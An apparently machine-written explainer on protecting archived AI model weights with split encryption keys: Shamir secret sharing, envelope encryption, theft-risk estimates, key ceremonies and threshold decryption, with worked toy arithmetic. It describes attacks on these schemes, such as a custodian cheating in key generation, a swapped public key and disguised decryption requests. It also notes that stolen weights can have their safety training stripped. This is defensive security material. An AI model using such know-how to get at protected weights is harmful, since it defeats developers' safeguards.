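# Split-key custody for offline backups and archives of AI model weights

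## What offline copies of model weights exist, and what does it mean to split their key?

Split-key custody protects an encryption key by dividing it among several people, so that no one of them can use it alone but an agreed number can use it together. AI developers could use this method to protect stored copies of their models that almost nobody opens, such as old versions, backups in case a data center burns down, and models they no longer offer.

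An offline copy contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Most of what that money bought ends up in the weights, so a thief who copies them avoids the expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network. RAND estimated the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an expert might work out the architecture from the weights.

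The developer's safeguards may not prevent misuse of a stolen copy. Some are separate programs on the developer's servers, such as filters that screen requests and tools that watch for abusive accounts, and they don't apply when someone runs the weights on other machines. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo that. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA warns that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behavior. The paper is about lawful users of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, but the same reasoning applies to thieves because it depends on possession of the weights. The developer also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at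 least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, one that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. RAND considered such size an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. That argument is good for data leaving over a network but weaker for a copy on a disk, because 1.56 terabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive that a person can carry out of a building.

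### Copies that no service reads

An offline copy is a stored copy of the weights, on disconnected media or in locked storage, that no running service reads. Served weights are loaded on machines that are answering requests, and they must always be accessible. On Microsoft's cloud, for example, each new machine that joins a service must load the weights before it can answer requests, as Microsoft's *Where should LLM weights live on AKS?* explains.

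Developers have three main reasons to keep offline copies. The first is to be able to return to an earlier version of a model. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training or at release, and a developer may archive a few, such as the model before the last rounds of training or the exact version that customers received. Engineers can then start new training from the old state or investigate a fault found later.

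Another reason to keep an offline copy is disaster recovery. A disaster-recovery copy duplicates a model still in use and is stored in another building or with another provider. Engineers open it only if a fire, a software error or an attacker destroys the working copy, or for a restore rehearsal, which is a planned test of whether they can recover the backup. The same weights may therefore be served in one place and offline in another, and the two copies can have quite different protection.

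AI companies have published little about their offline copies of model weights or about splitting the keys that decrypt them. Archives and off-site backups are routine in large computing operations, so AI companies probably keep both, but they have mostly not disclosed how many copies exist, where they are or who can decrypt them.

More is publicly known about offline copies of retired models, the remaining kind. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. When OpenAI retired GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He made the promise in a social media farewell, which is weak evidence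 of how OpenAI stores weights, but it does describe an offline copy.

Retirement does not always take a model offline. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives January 5, 2026 as that model's retirement date, but paying users of the company's chat service can still talk to it. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but change nothing, for the time being, in the API, which customers' software uses to call its models. In both cases, the company kept serving the weights after the announced retirement.

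Engineers also use the word "checkpoint" for a copy of a model's state saved during training, which is not an offline copy. *LayerCheck* (Sun and Huang, 2026) defines checkpointing as periodically storing that state for recovery, meaning recovery of a training run that has crashed. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) cites a reported failure rate of 43.4% for the training of Alibaba's Unicron model, and describes runs that save their state as often as every iteration, that is, at every update of the weights. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps small records of recent changes in the memory of the training machines and their neighbors, and moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. With this system, checkpoints took less than ten seconds for models of up to 40 billion parameters.

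Software writes training checkpoints and reads them back within seconds or minutes of a failure, so there is no time to gather several people to unlock a file each time a processor fails. A checkpoint becomes an offline copy only when somebody moves it where the run cannot access it and locks it away. Full checkpoints left in remote storage after a run ends are hard to classify, because no process reads them any longer but nobody has locked them away.

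### Two layers of encryption

A computer can easily encrypt a file of one or two terabytes. A thief who takes the encrypted file without its key can't use it, so the developer has to guard the key instead of the file. The key is much smaller. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses 256-bit keys to encrypt data in its key-management service, and 256 bits is 32 bytes, about the length of a short sentence.

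The usual arrangement, which AWS calls envelope encryption, has two layers. A computer generates a random data key and encrypts the weight files with it. The computer then encrypts the data key under another key, the wrapping key, and erases the unencrypted data key. The encrypted data key can safely be stored with the files because it is useless without the wrapping key. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, a request to AWS's service for a data key returns an unencrypted copy for immediate use and an encrypted copy to store with the data. To open the archive, an operator uses the wrapping key to decrypt the data key and the data key to decrypt the weights.

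The second layer lets the developer replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key, leaving the terabytes of encrypted weights unchanged. Each model in an archive can also have its own data key, with one wrapping key covering them all. The encryption method that AWS uses adds a check value for detecting changes to the encrypted file, which is useful for a copy that may lie untouched for ten years.

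Even with two layers of encryption, one key still needs protection. One could encrypt the wrapping key under a third key, and that under a fourth, but AWS concedes that one key must ultimately exist in plain form. Shamir wrote in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) that further encryptions "change the problem rather than solve it". Splitting is a way to protect the last key in the chain. In an archive of model weights that is the wrapping key, so custodians divide only a few dozen bytes among themselves. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 49 billion times larger than a 32-byte key.

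A developer could in principle split the weights instead of the key, but in Shamir's scheme each piece is as large as the original, so three custodians of Kimi K3 would each have to store 1.56 terabytes. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020), a study of how people use such schemes in practice, therefore separates the sensitive information from the secret that is split. In one of its scenarios, a journalist named Alice encrypts a source's files on a laptop, puts the laptop in a bank deposit box, and splits only the key among herself and two colleagues so that any two of them can recover it. When one colleague later loses his piece, the other two pieces still open the files. But Kacsmar and colleagues point out that destroying the only laptop would destroy the files, even if the key survived. A developer who splits a key therefore still needs several copies of the encrypted weights.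 Extra copies are fairly harmless, since none can be decrypted without the key.

### Shamir's scheme, with numbers

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, began his paper with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. For any five scientists, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can, so every group of five needs its own lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist must carry a key for every group that excludes him, and the scheme is impractical because that comes to 252 keys.

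Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks. It turns a secret into n pieces, now usually called shares, and the people or systems that hold them are called custodians. Any t of the shares make the secret easy to compute, but with t − 1 or fewer, every possible value of the secret remains equally likely. (Shamir wrote k where most later authors write t.) The smallest group that can recover the secret is called a quorum, written t-of-n, for instance 2-of-3.

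The 2-of-3 case rests on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, and one point does not. Let the secret be 42. The person setting up the scheme draws a random slope, say 15, and writes down the line

f(x) = 42 + 15x

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The shares are the heights at 1, 2 and 3:

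- f(1) = 42 + 15 = 57
- f(2) = 42 + 30 = 72
- f(3) = 42 + 45 = 87

The first custodian receives 57, the second 72 and the third 87, each along with the number of their share. The line is then erased.

Suppose the first and third custodians meet. The line rises by 30 between x = 1 and x = 3, from 57 to 87, so its slope is 15. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 57 − 15 = 42. Shares 1 and 2 give the same answer, as do shares 2 and 3.

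Now suppose that a thief has only the first share. The thief knows that the secret plus the slope leaves 57 modulo 97, and nothing else. For every candidate secret from 0 to 96 there is exactly one slope that fits. Four of the 97 cases are enough to show the pattern:

| Candidate secret | Slope that fits | Share 1 | What share 3 would then be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 57 | 74 |
| 42 | 15 | 57 | 87 |
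| 58 | 96 | 57 | 55 |
| 90 | 64 | 57 | 88 |

In the third row, 58 + 96 = 154, and subtracting 97 leaves 57. All four lines fit the stolen share, and the thief would need a second share to tell them apart. Because the slope was chosen at random from all 97 possibilities, including zero, every candidate is equally likely.

With ordinary whole numbers and a slope that is never negative, a share of 57 would show that the secret is at most 57. Wrapping around at 97 removes that hint, but it also changes how division works. If the secret were 90 and the slope 64, shares 1 and 3 would be 57 and 88. The rise is 31 over two steps, so finding the slope means dividing 31 by 2. Modulo 97, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves 1. Multiplying 31 by 49 gives 1,519, which leaves 64, the right slope. A prime modulus guarantees that every division of this kind has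 an answer.

Schemes that require more than two shares use curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, so a 3-of-5 scheme hides the secret in a random parabola and gives out five points on it. In general, a t-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. The arithmetic works for any choice of t and n, so an archive can choose them based on the risk of thefts, deaths and lost shares. A real scheme also needs far more than 97 possible secrets, because anyone with the encrypted weights could try 97 keys in turn. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values.

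Kacsmar and colleagues call the construction information-theoretically secure, which means that unlimited computing power would not help someone who has too few shares. This guarantee covers only the shares. Ordinary encryption protects the weight files, as well as the messages that carry shares to custodians unless people hand the shares over in person. That encryption is secure only because nobody knows a feasible way to break it.

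### A split key and a shared key

Splitting a key is easy to confuse with two simpler methods. Cutting a 32-byte key into two 16-byte halves also means that two people are needed to open the archive, but each half reveals half of the key, and losing either one makes the archive permanently unreadable. Giving several people the same key protects against loss but creates a worse problem, because each of them can open the archive alone and a thief need only target the most careless one.

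Shamir set out the dilemma in his paper. A key in one well-guarded place is safe from thieves but a single breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage can make it inaccessible. Copies in several places cure that and increase the danger of burglary, betrayal and human error. A split key does reasonably well on both counts. With invented figures, suppose that in some period each storage place has a 1% chance of a theft and a separate 1% chance of losing what it holds, and that the places are independent of one another:

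| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can open the archive | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One key in one place | 1% | 1% |
| The same key in three places | about 3% | 0.0001% |
| A 2-of-3 split across three places | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Three identical copies protect best against loss but worst against theft, where they are about a hundred times worse than splitting the key. These results depend on the storage places being independent. If one administrator can reach two of the three shares, the 0.03% in the last row is wrong, and the archive again depends on a single person.

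In another scenario in *Mind the Gap*, Alice, Bob and Carol each carry a USB stick holding one share of a 2-of-3 key, and border officers take Alice's. The officers can learn nothing about the key from that share alone, and Alice can still recover the key using Bob's and Carol's shares. If each of them had carried the full key, the officers would now have it.

A split key exists whole at certain moments. Someone has to create it before dividing it, which is why Alice, in that scenario, has to delete everything from the laptop she used. The key is whole again when a quorum combines its shares. In Shamir's own example, a company's check-signing machine reads three executives' magnetic cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and later destroys it. Anyone who controls the machine while that copy exists can take the key without stealing any cards. Threshold decryption removes the exposure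 at the time of use, because each custodian computes a partial result and nobody ever assembles the key.

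## Why does a quorum protect a rarely opened copy more than a model being served?

A split key protects weights only while they are encrypted. The custodians cannot stop a thief who reads the weights from the memory of a machine that has already decrypted them. The protection a quorum adds therefore depends on how much of the time a copy stays encrypted, and on whether the thief could take the same weights from somewhere else.

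### Served weights need an automatic key

A model cannot answer requests while its weights are encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that computing each answer requires the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. Every machine that serves the model must therefore obtain the data key, decrypt the weights and keep them decrypted for as long as it runs.

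In the paper's reference design, machines do all this without human help. The serving software runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if the code is altered, and signs a statement of the result. The software sends this statement to a key management service, which holds the wrapping key. The service checks the statement, decrypts the data key and returns it in a form that only the trusted environment can read. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes much the same sequence for the company's hardware.

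Suppose a developer serves a model on 1,000 machines, and each one reloads the weights once a week because of updates, faults and swings in demand. The key service then releases the key 52,000 times a year, or about once every ten minutes. If three custodians each spent five minutes on every request, they would work a total of 13,000 hours a year, roughly as much as seven full-time employees. A large AI company could afford that, but the custodians would see about 142 nearly identical requests a day, almost all of them legitimate, and would probably soon approve an illegitimate one out of habit. Waiting for their approval would also delay recovery after a power failure, when all 1,000 machines might restart at once.

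The software company HashiCorp had the same problem with Vault, which businesses use to store passwords and keys. By default, Vault splits its own key with Shamir's scheme, and custodians must enter enough shares to unlock each server after it restarts. A quorum of three would have to enter 156,000 shares a year on the imaginary fleet above. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* calls unlocking with shares "a very manual process" and recommends that most users instead have a trusted device or online service unlock Vault automatically. HashiCorp kept the quorum for rare operations, such as creating a credential with full administrative rights. Vault stores secrets rather than models, but the comparison is fair because frequent restarts made the quorum impractical.

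### Hours in plaintext

A developer could ask the quorum to approve a whole week's reloads at once, which would reduce the 52,000 approvals to 52. A machine that failed in midweek would still need the key, so some service would have to hold it between meetings. More importantly, batching does nothing about the time that the weights spend in plaintext, meaning unencrypted. With the same invented fleet, and an archive that engineers open only for two restore rehearsals a year of one day each, the comparison is:

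| | Served model | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Key releases per year | 52,000 | 2 |
| Hours per year in plaintext | 8,760 | 48 |
| Part of the year in which a quorum stands between a thief and the weights | none | 99.5% |

The served model spends about 180 times as long in plaintext as the rarely opened copy. If each of the 1,000 machines serving it holds all the weights, a thief also has 1,000 places to steal them from instead of one.

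Hours are a crude measure of risk. A thief who learns the date of a rehearsal will concentrate on that day, so an hour of rehearsal may well be more dangerous than an hour of ordinary service. But the custodians decide when and where to rehearse, and they can use a single machine in a locked room without a network connection. A served model cannot be isolated this way. RAND noted that most uses of frontier models require them to be online and available.

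Trusted execution environments reduce the risk of serving a model for all 8,760 hours of the year. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, they stop the host machine's administrator from reading the weights in memory and an attacker from pulling unencrypted weights off a disk. But a served model is still exposed all year to the threats NVIDIA lists as not covered, including flaws in the serving software, physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the key service.

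For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. The fleet above has a reload every ten minutes, so its key service would hardly ever be offline, whereas an archive needs the service only twice a year.

### A thief takes the easiest copy

So far the comparison has treated each copy separately, but a thief needs only one. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies", such as backups, researchers' local copies and forgotten training checkpoints. RAND warns that such copies can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn that insecure backups of the weights may defeat their own design, which covers only the serving of a model.

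RAND's examples come from outside AI. Uber kept backups of its user databases in a less secure environment than its working systems, and attackers accessed the backups. A thief stole a U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held copies of records on 17.5 million people. These cases show that secondary copies are often less well protected, but they don't show how frequently thieves target archives of model weights.

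The argument also works in reverse. When the archive is well guarded and the live service is the weaker target, further protection for the archive removes only one route. Assume that in a given year a thief has a 10% chance of getting a served model's weights through the live service and a 5% chance of getting them from the archive, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one route succeeds is

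1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

Now suppose that splitting the key cuts the archive risk tenfold, to 0.5%. The total becomes

1 − 0.90 × 0.995 = 10.45%

or about 10.5%. For a retired model with no live copy, the same measure lowers the total from 5% to 0.5%.

The quorum cuts the yearly risk of theft by about 4 percentage points for the served model and 4.5 for the retired one. That removes nine-tenths of the risk to the retired model but less than three-tenths of the risk to the served one, which still has a one-in-ten chance of being stolen each year.

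Even the 4-point gain for the served model is probably an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that a different thief tries each route. A single thief who studied both would choose the live service, with its 10% chance, whether or not the developer had split the archive key, so the quorum would provide no benefit. The true gain is between zero and 4 points, depending on how freely thieves can switch targets.

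If the figures were reversed, with 10% for the archive and 5% for the live service, the same calculating thief would start with the archive. Splitting its key would push the thief to the live service and halve the risk. A neglected backup fits this description, as in the Uber case. But a developer could get much of that improvement more cheaply by encrypting the backup properly and keeping its key in a well-run key service, and should do so before considering a quorum.

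### Which copies gain most

It follows that a quorum adds most where no other copy of the same weights is within a thief's reach:

| Copy | Where else a thief could get the same weights | What a quorum removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that nobody runs | Nowhere | Most of the theft risk |
| Retired model that no service runs | Nowhere | Most of the theft risk |
| Earlier checkpoint of a served model | Nowhere, but the served version may be a good substitute | Most of the risk to that version |
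| Recovery copy of a served model | The machines that serve it | In the example, at most 4 of 14.5 points |
| Open-weight model | A public download | Nothing |

A company's label for a model, such as "retired" or "unreleased", doesn't reliably show which row applies. Anthropic still serves Claude Opus 3 after retiring it, so the archived copy is in effect a recovery copy. An unreleased model that employees use every day also has a live copy inside the company.

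The benefit of a quorum is less clear for a checkpoint saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. That version exists only in the archive, so a thief can't take it from the live service. But a thief who steals the served version can undo much of that training, so the older version only saves some work, which may or may not be worth a separate theft.

Retired models also benefit more from a quorum because they are stored for longer. A developer such as Anthropic means to keep them for as long as it exists. Over ten years, a 5% yearly risk of theft adds up to about a 40% chance, while a 0.5% yearly risk adds up to about 5%. A recovery copy matters only while its model is in service, and a quorum would delay its use because engineers would have to gather custodians during an outage, a problem that retired models don't have.

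### Old weights lose value

The table ranks copies by the chance of theft and does not include the harm a theft would do. For old models that harm may be very small, since a thief has little reason to steal a model weaker than one anybody can download.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 on the index, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152. By this measure, a thief who stole GPT-4 from OpenAI's "special hard drive" would have a weaker model than one whose weights are already public.

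Other estimates of the lag differ slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives about three months as of October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot tune their models to, and suggests that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show. Its data are imperfect, but doubling the four-month estimate would still give only eight months.

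A model that a company retires two years after release will thus usually be well behind free alternatives when it enters the archive. If a theft matters only in the first year, the quorum's benefit for a retired model falls from about 35 points over ten years to 4.5 points, a cut of nearly nine-tenths. The objection is weaker for an unreleased model, which may be ahead of everything on the market when the developer stores it.

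Someone who wants a model that refuses nothing doesn't need to break in, because they can download a newer open one and strip its guardrails, a weakness that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions. The common reply that an old model without safeguards still appeals to criminals is therefore not convincing on its own.

The better reply is that open models still lack some dangerous skills. The gap between open and closed models appears to be wider in cyberattack skills than in general ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI put the lag at four to seven months,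 down from six to ten months for earlier open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for the successor, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the U.S. government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

By these figures, a stolen model stays useful for longer, but still only for half a year to a year. The figures are averages or single comparisons, though, and the lag on a particular skill could be much longer. In April 2026, AISI recorded unusually large jumps in cyber capability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no model available for download that month could have replaced either. If a developer trained a model for a hazardous specialty, such as pathogen design, and nobody published a comparable one, its archive might stay worth stealing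 for many years.

Age therefore affects priority among the copies at the top of the table. Unreleased and recently retired models come first, along with any archived model that has a dangerous skill open models haven't matched. A quorum reduces theft risk just as much for an ordinary model from several years ago, but much less is at stake. A competitor may still want its weights, but that theft would be a commercial loss that probably shrinks over time.

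### Approving the software instead of each use

People can have some control over served weights by approving the rule a machine follows to release the keys, even though they cannot approve 52,000 releases themselves. NVIDIA describes a system in which the model's owner lists the fingerprints of approved software and sets the conditions for release, and the key service gives the key only to machines that meet them. A developer could require several people to agree before anyone changes that list.

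Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator account that a model's owner holds with a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to grant himself permission to decrypt. He needs only that one account and never has to break the encryption. If changing the policy required three people's consent, he would have to compromise three accounts, assuming the administrator could not switch off the requirement.

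The number of approvals would be manageable, because the program that loads the weights can be the same for many models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed one might rarely need to change. But each decision would be harder. A custodian asked to open an archive for a rehearsal only needs to confirm that the rehearsal is scheduled. A person approving new serving software has to judge whether the code could leak the weights, and whether the finished program really comes from that code, because an attacker may have tampered with the system that builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives exactly the same result every time, so that different parties can each build the program and compare results. Every approver could then check the fingerprint independently.

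Such control is an approval rule that the key service's software enforces without splitting a key. The service still holds the whole wrapping key and has to stay online to hand out data keys, so an attacker who controls the service can ignore the rule. Running the service inside a trusted execution environment, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic also propose, would protect against that, though they warn that it is difficult to engineer. An approval rule also doesn't shorten the 8,760 hours. If the software that three people approved has a flaw, a thief can exploit it to reach plaintext weights at any time of year.

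Splitting the key to a recovery copy becomes more worthwhile when the live service has better controls. If an approval rule halves the live risk in the earlier example, from 10% to 5%, and the archive risk is also 5%, the total risk is 9.75%. A quorum on the archive lowers that to about 5.5%, a 44% reduction, compared with 28% when the live risk was 10%. Recovery copies come late in the ranking partly because served models are so exposed, and they move up as developers reduce that exposure.

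## How is a checkpoint sealed so that only a quorum can open it?

A developer who archives models under a split key has to create the wrapping key, seal each new checkpoint, check the stored files over the years, and open one when there is good reason. AI developers have published little about their archives, so most of the evidence comes from cryptographers and electronic elections, where officials have long split the key that decrypts the votes.

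### Creating the wrapping key

The most useful wrapping key for an archive is a key pair. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the private key can decrypt. The custodians hold shares of the private key, and every machine that makes backups can store the public key openly.

The custodians can create the key pair in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed session. They use a new computer that has never been on a network. It generates the pair, splits the private key with Shamir's scheme and writes each share to a separate smart card. The custodians then destroy the computer. The process is most vulnerable during the few minutes when the whole private key exists on that machine. An archive key may stay in use for ten years, so a tampered program that leaked it during the ceremony would expose every checkpoint sealed in that decade.

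With distributed key generation, the custodians create the key jointly, and it never exists in one place. Election software does this for ElGamal encryption, which uses powers of a fixed number. In a toy version, the fixed number is 2 and all multiplication is modulo 23. The powers of 2 then repeat after eleven values, so exponents wrap around at 11. The private key is an exponent s, and the public key is 2^s modulo 23. With numbers of realistic size, computing the public key is fast, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from it on an ordinary computer.

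*REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira about the people who hold election keys, describes a simple form of the method. Each custodian picks a secret exponent and publishes a shared base raised to that exponent. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the published numbers is the public key for the sum of the secrets. For example, with base 2 modulo 23, custodians who pick 4, 8 and 6 publish 16, 3 and 18, and anyone can multiply these to get the public key, 13. The private key is 4 + 8 + 6 = 18, or 7 modulo 11, but no one ever computes it.

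This form needs every custodian at every opening, and one lost secret makes the archive unreadable. Benaloh and colleagues mention a fix for three people sitting around a table, in which each gives a copy of their secret to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three secrets, so this is a 2-of-3 scheme. The key generation takes about a dozen lines of Python, which a knowledgeable custodian can read during the ceremony.

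For larger quorums, election systems use a protocol devised by Pedersen. Each custodian hides their secret in a random curve of their own, as in Shamir's scheme, and sends every other custodian one point on it. With a quorum of two the curves are lines, and the three custodians above might choose these:

| | Point for custodian 1 | Point for custodian 2 | Point for custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
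| Custodian 1's line, 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Custodian 2's line, 8 + 2x | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Custodian 3's line, 6 + 7x | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Sum modulo 11, the custodian's share | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the shares 10, 2 and 5 lie on a line whose value at x = 0, which is 7, is the private key. Each custodian also publishes 2 raised to each of the two numbers that define their line, so the others can check the points they receive. Custodian 1 publishes 2^4 = 16 and 2^5, which leaves a remainder of 9. Custodian 3, who received the point 8 from custodian 1, confirms that 2^8 and 16 × 9^3 both leave a remainder of 3.

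The custodian who publishes last can cheat. Suppose the third custodian waits for the others to publish 16 and 3, and then publishes 4. The product is 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and 8 is 2^3. The third custodian therefore knows that the private key is 3 and can open the archive alone, while the others see nothing unusual. The usual defense is to make each custodian prove that they know the exponent behind their published number, without revealing it. The cheater chose 4 only to make the remainder 8 and, with realistic numbers, would not know its exponent, so they could not give this proof.

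Pedersen's checks also stop this attack, but only if at least t custodians are honest. With a 3-of-5 quorum, that is true whenever there are too few cheaters to open the archive themselves. With a 4-of-5 quorum, three cheaters are too few to open the archive, but they leave only two honest custodians when the checks need four. Benaloh and colleagues found that one of the few published descriptions of threshold key generation for elections overlooks this problem, and that the voting system Belenios cites that description as its proof of security. Belenios is still safe because it requires each custodian to provide an extra proof, which the description omits.

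Pedersen's protocol is also harder to run. The custodians must all be present at the same time, or come back several times, and they need secure channels for sending each other points. Benaloh and colleagues think that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing the code during a ceremony. An archive creates its key perhaps once in several years, so a long day of preparation is acceptable, and the custodians can have the code reviewed in advance. For a 2-of-3 quorum, the version with copies passed to the left is probably the better choice because it leaves little to get wrong.

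### Sealing a checkpoint

When engineers pick a checkpoint for the archive, a backup program seals it without any custodian present. It encrypts the files with a fresh data key, wraps that key with the public key and stores the wrapped key next to the files. AES-GCM, the usual method for encrypting the files, can handle at most about 69 gigabytes in one pass, so a model the size of Kimi K3 must be split into at least 23 pieces. The program also computes a hash of everything it has stored, records the hash separately and erases the data key.

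In the toy version of ElGamal, suppose the data key is 18. To wrap it, the program picks a random exponent, say 3, and computes 2^3 = 8. It also raises the public key, 13, to the same exponent, which leaves a remainder of 12. The program uses this 12 as a mask and multiplies the data key by it to get 18 × 12 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9. It stores the pair (8, 9) and erases the exponent and the data key. A real program would turn the mask into a symmetric key and use that to encrypt the 32-byte data key.

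The backup program uses a public wrapping key, so it keeps no secret that opens older backups. A symmetric key both wraps and unwraps, so the program would have to hold that secret permanently. If a developer seals one checkpoint a month and an attacker takes over the backup machine in the 37th month, the attacker can read that month's weights as they pass through, and those of later months until someone notices. The 36 earlier checkpoints stay closed, whereas with a symmetric key the attacker could open them all if they could reach the stored files.

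A public key must be protected against replacement, though it need not be secret. An attacker who swaps in his own public key can open every checkpoint sealed afterwards, and the custodians can open none of them. Benaloh and colleagues raise the same problem for elections, where trustees must verify that the key in use is the one they generated. Custodians can each keep a fingerprint of the public key and compare it, say every month, with the fingerprint of the key on the backup machine. Without this check, a swap might go undetected until the next restore rehearsal.

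Giving each checkpoint its own data key limits how much is exposed when one is opened. If 40 checkpoints shared a data key, engineers who opened one for a rehearsal would have the key to the other 39.

### Checking the files without opening them

The check value that AES-GCM adds to the encrypted files would reveal damage from disk decay, but verifying it requires the data key, which only a quorum can recover. A developer who relied on that check alone would have to gather the custodians and decrypt the weights for every inspection.

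A hash of the encrypted files avoids both. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. A technician without any key can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one. For a 1.56-terabyte model on a hard drive that reads 200 megabytes a second, this takes a little over two hours. If each piece is hashed separately, the technician can also tell which piece is damaged and replace it from another copy.

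The record of hashes should be kept where an attacker who can alter the files cannot reach it, such as with the custodians. Anyone able to change both could damage the archive and then alter the record to match.

A matching hash shows only that the files are the ones the backup program wrote. If the program encrypted the wrong files, or wrapped the data key under the wrong public key, the archive would be useless even if every hash matched for ten years, and only trying to open it would reveal the error.

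### Opening one checkpoint

To open a checkpoint, someone sends the custodians a request that names the checkpoint, the reason for opening it and the machine that will restore it. Each custodian who agrees helps unwrap the checkpoint's data key, and the key goes to the named machine, which decrypts the weights.

The custodians can contribute in two ways. One is to send their shares to the restoring machine, which recombines them into the private key and uses it to unwrap the data key. The machine then briefly holds the whole private key, which can open every checkpoint sealed under the matching public key, including later ones. An attacker who controls the machine during a single rehearsal could copy the key and later open the other 39 checkpoints.

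The alternative is threshold decryption. Suppose custodians 1 and 3, with shares 10 and 5, want to unwrap the pair (8, 9). Each raises the stored number 8 to the power of their share:

- custodian 1 computes 8^10, which leaves 3
- custodian 3 computes 8^5, which leaves 16

They send these partial results to the restoring machine and keep their shares. The machine now has to find 8^7, the mask, without knowing that the private key is 7. The height at zero of a line through points 1 and 3 is a fixed combination of the two heights,

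f(0) = (3 × f(1) − f(3)) / 2

which modulo 11 is the same as 7 × f(1) + 5 × f(3). With the real shares, 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7. The machine does this sum in the exponents, by raising the partial results to the powers 7 and 5 and multiplying:

3^7 × 16^5 leaves 2 × 6 = 12

The backup program used this same mask, 12, so dividing the masked key, 9, by 12 modulo 23 gives the data key, 18. In general, a custodian with share z_i computes the partial result c^(z_i) from a stored number c. The mask is the product of these partial results, each raised to a coefficient that depends only on which custodians took part.

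The backup program picks a new random exponent for each checkpoint, so the mask and the partial results are useful only for this one. Custodians should still encrypt their partial results for the named machine, because anyone who collects a quorum of them can compute the mask.

Custodians also have to check what they are decrypting, because plain ElGamal lets a thief disguise a request. To open a particular checkpoint, he can multiply its stored number by 2^x, for an x he chooses, and present the result as the wrapped key of a harmless old model. The custodians return the mask for the altered number, and he divides it by the x-th power of the public key to get the checkpoint's mask. Custodians can prevent this by accepting only wrapped keys that match the hashes recorded at sealing. Election trustees must similarly validate the ciphertexts they decrypt.

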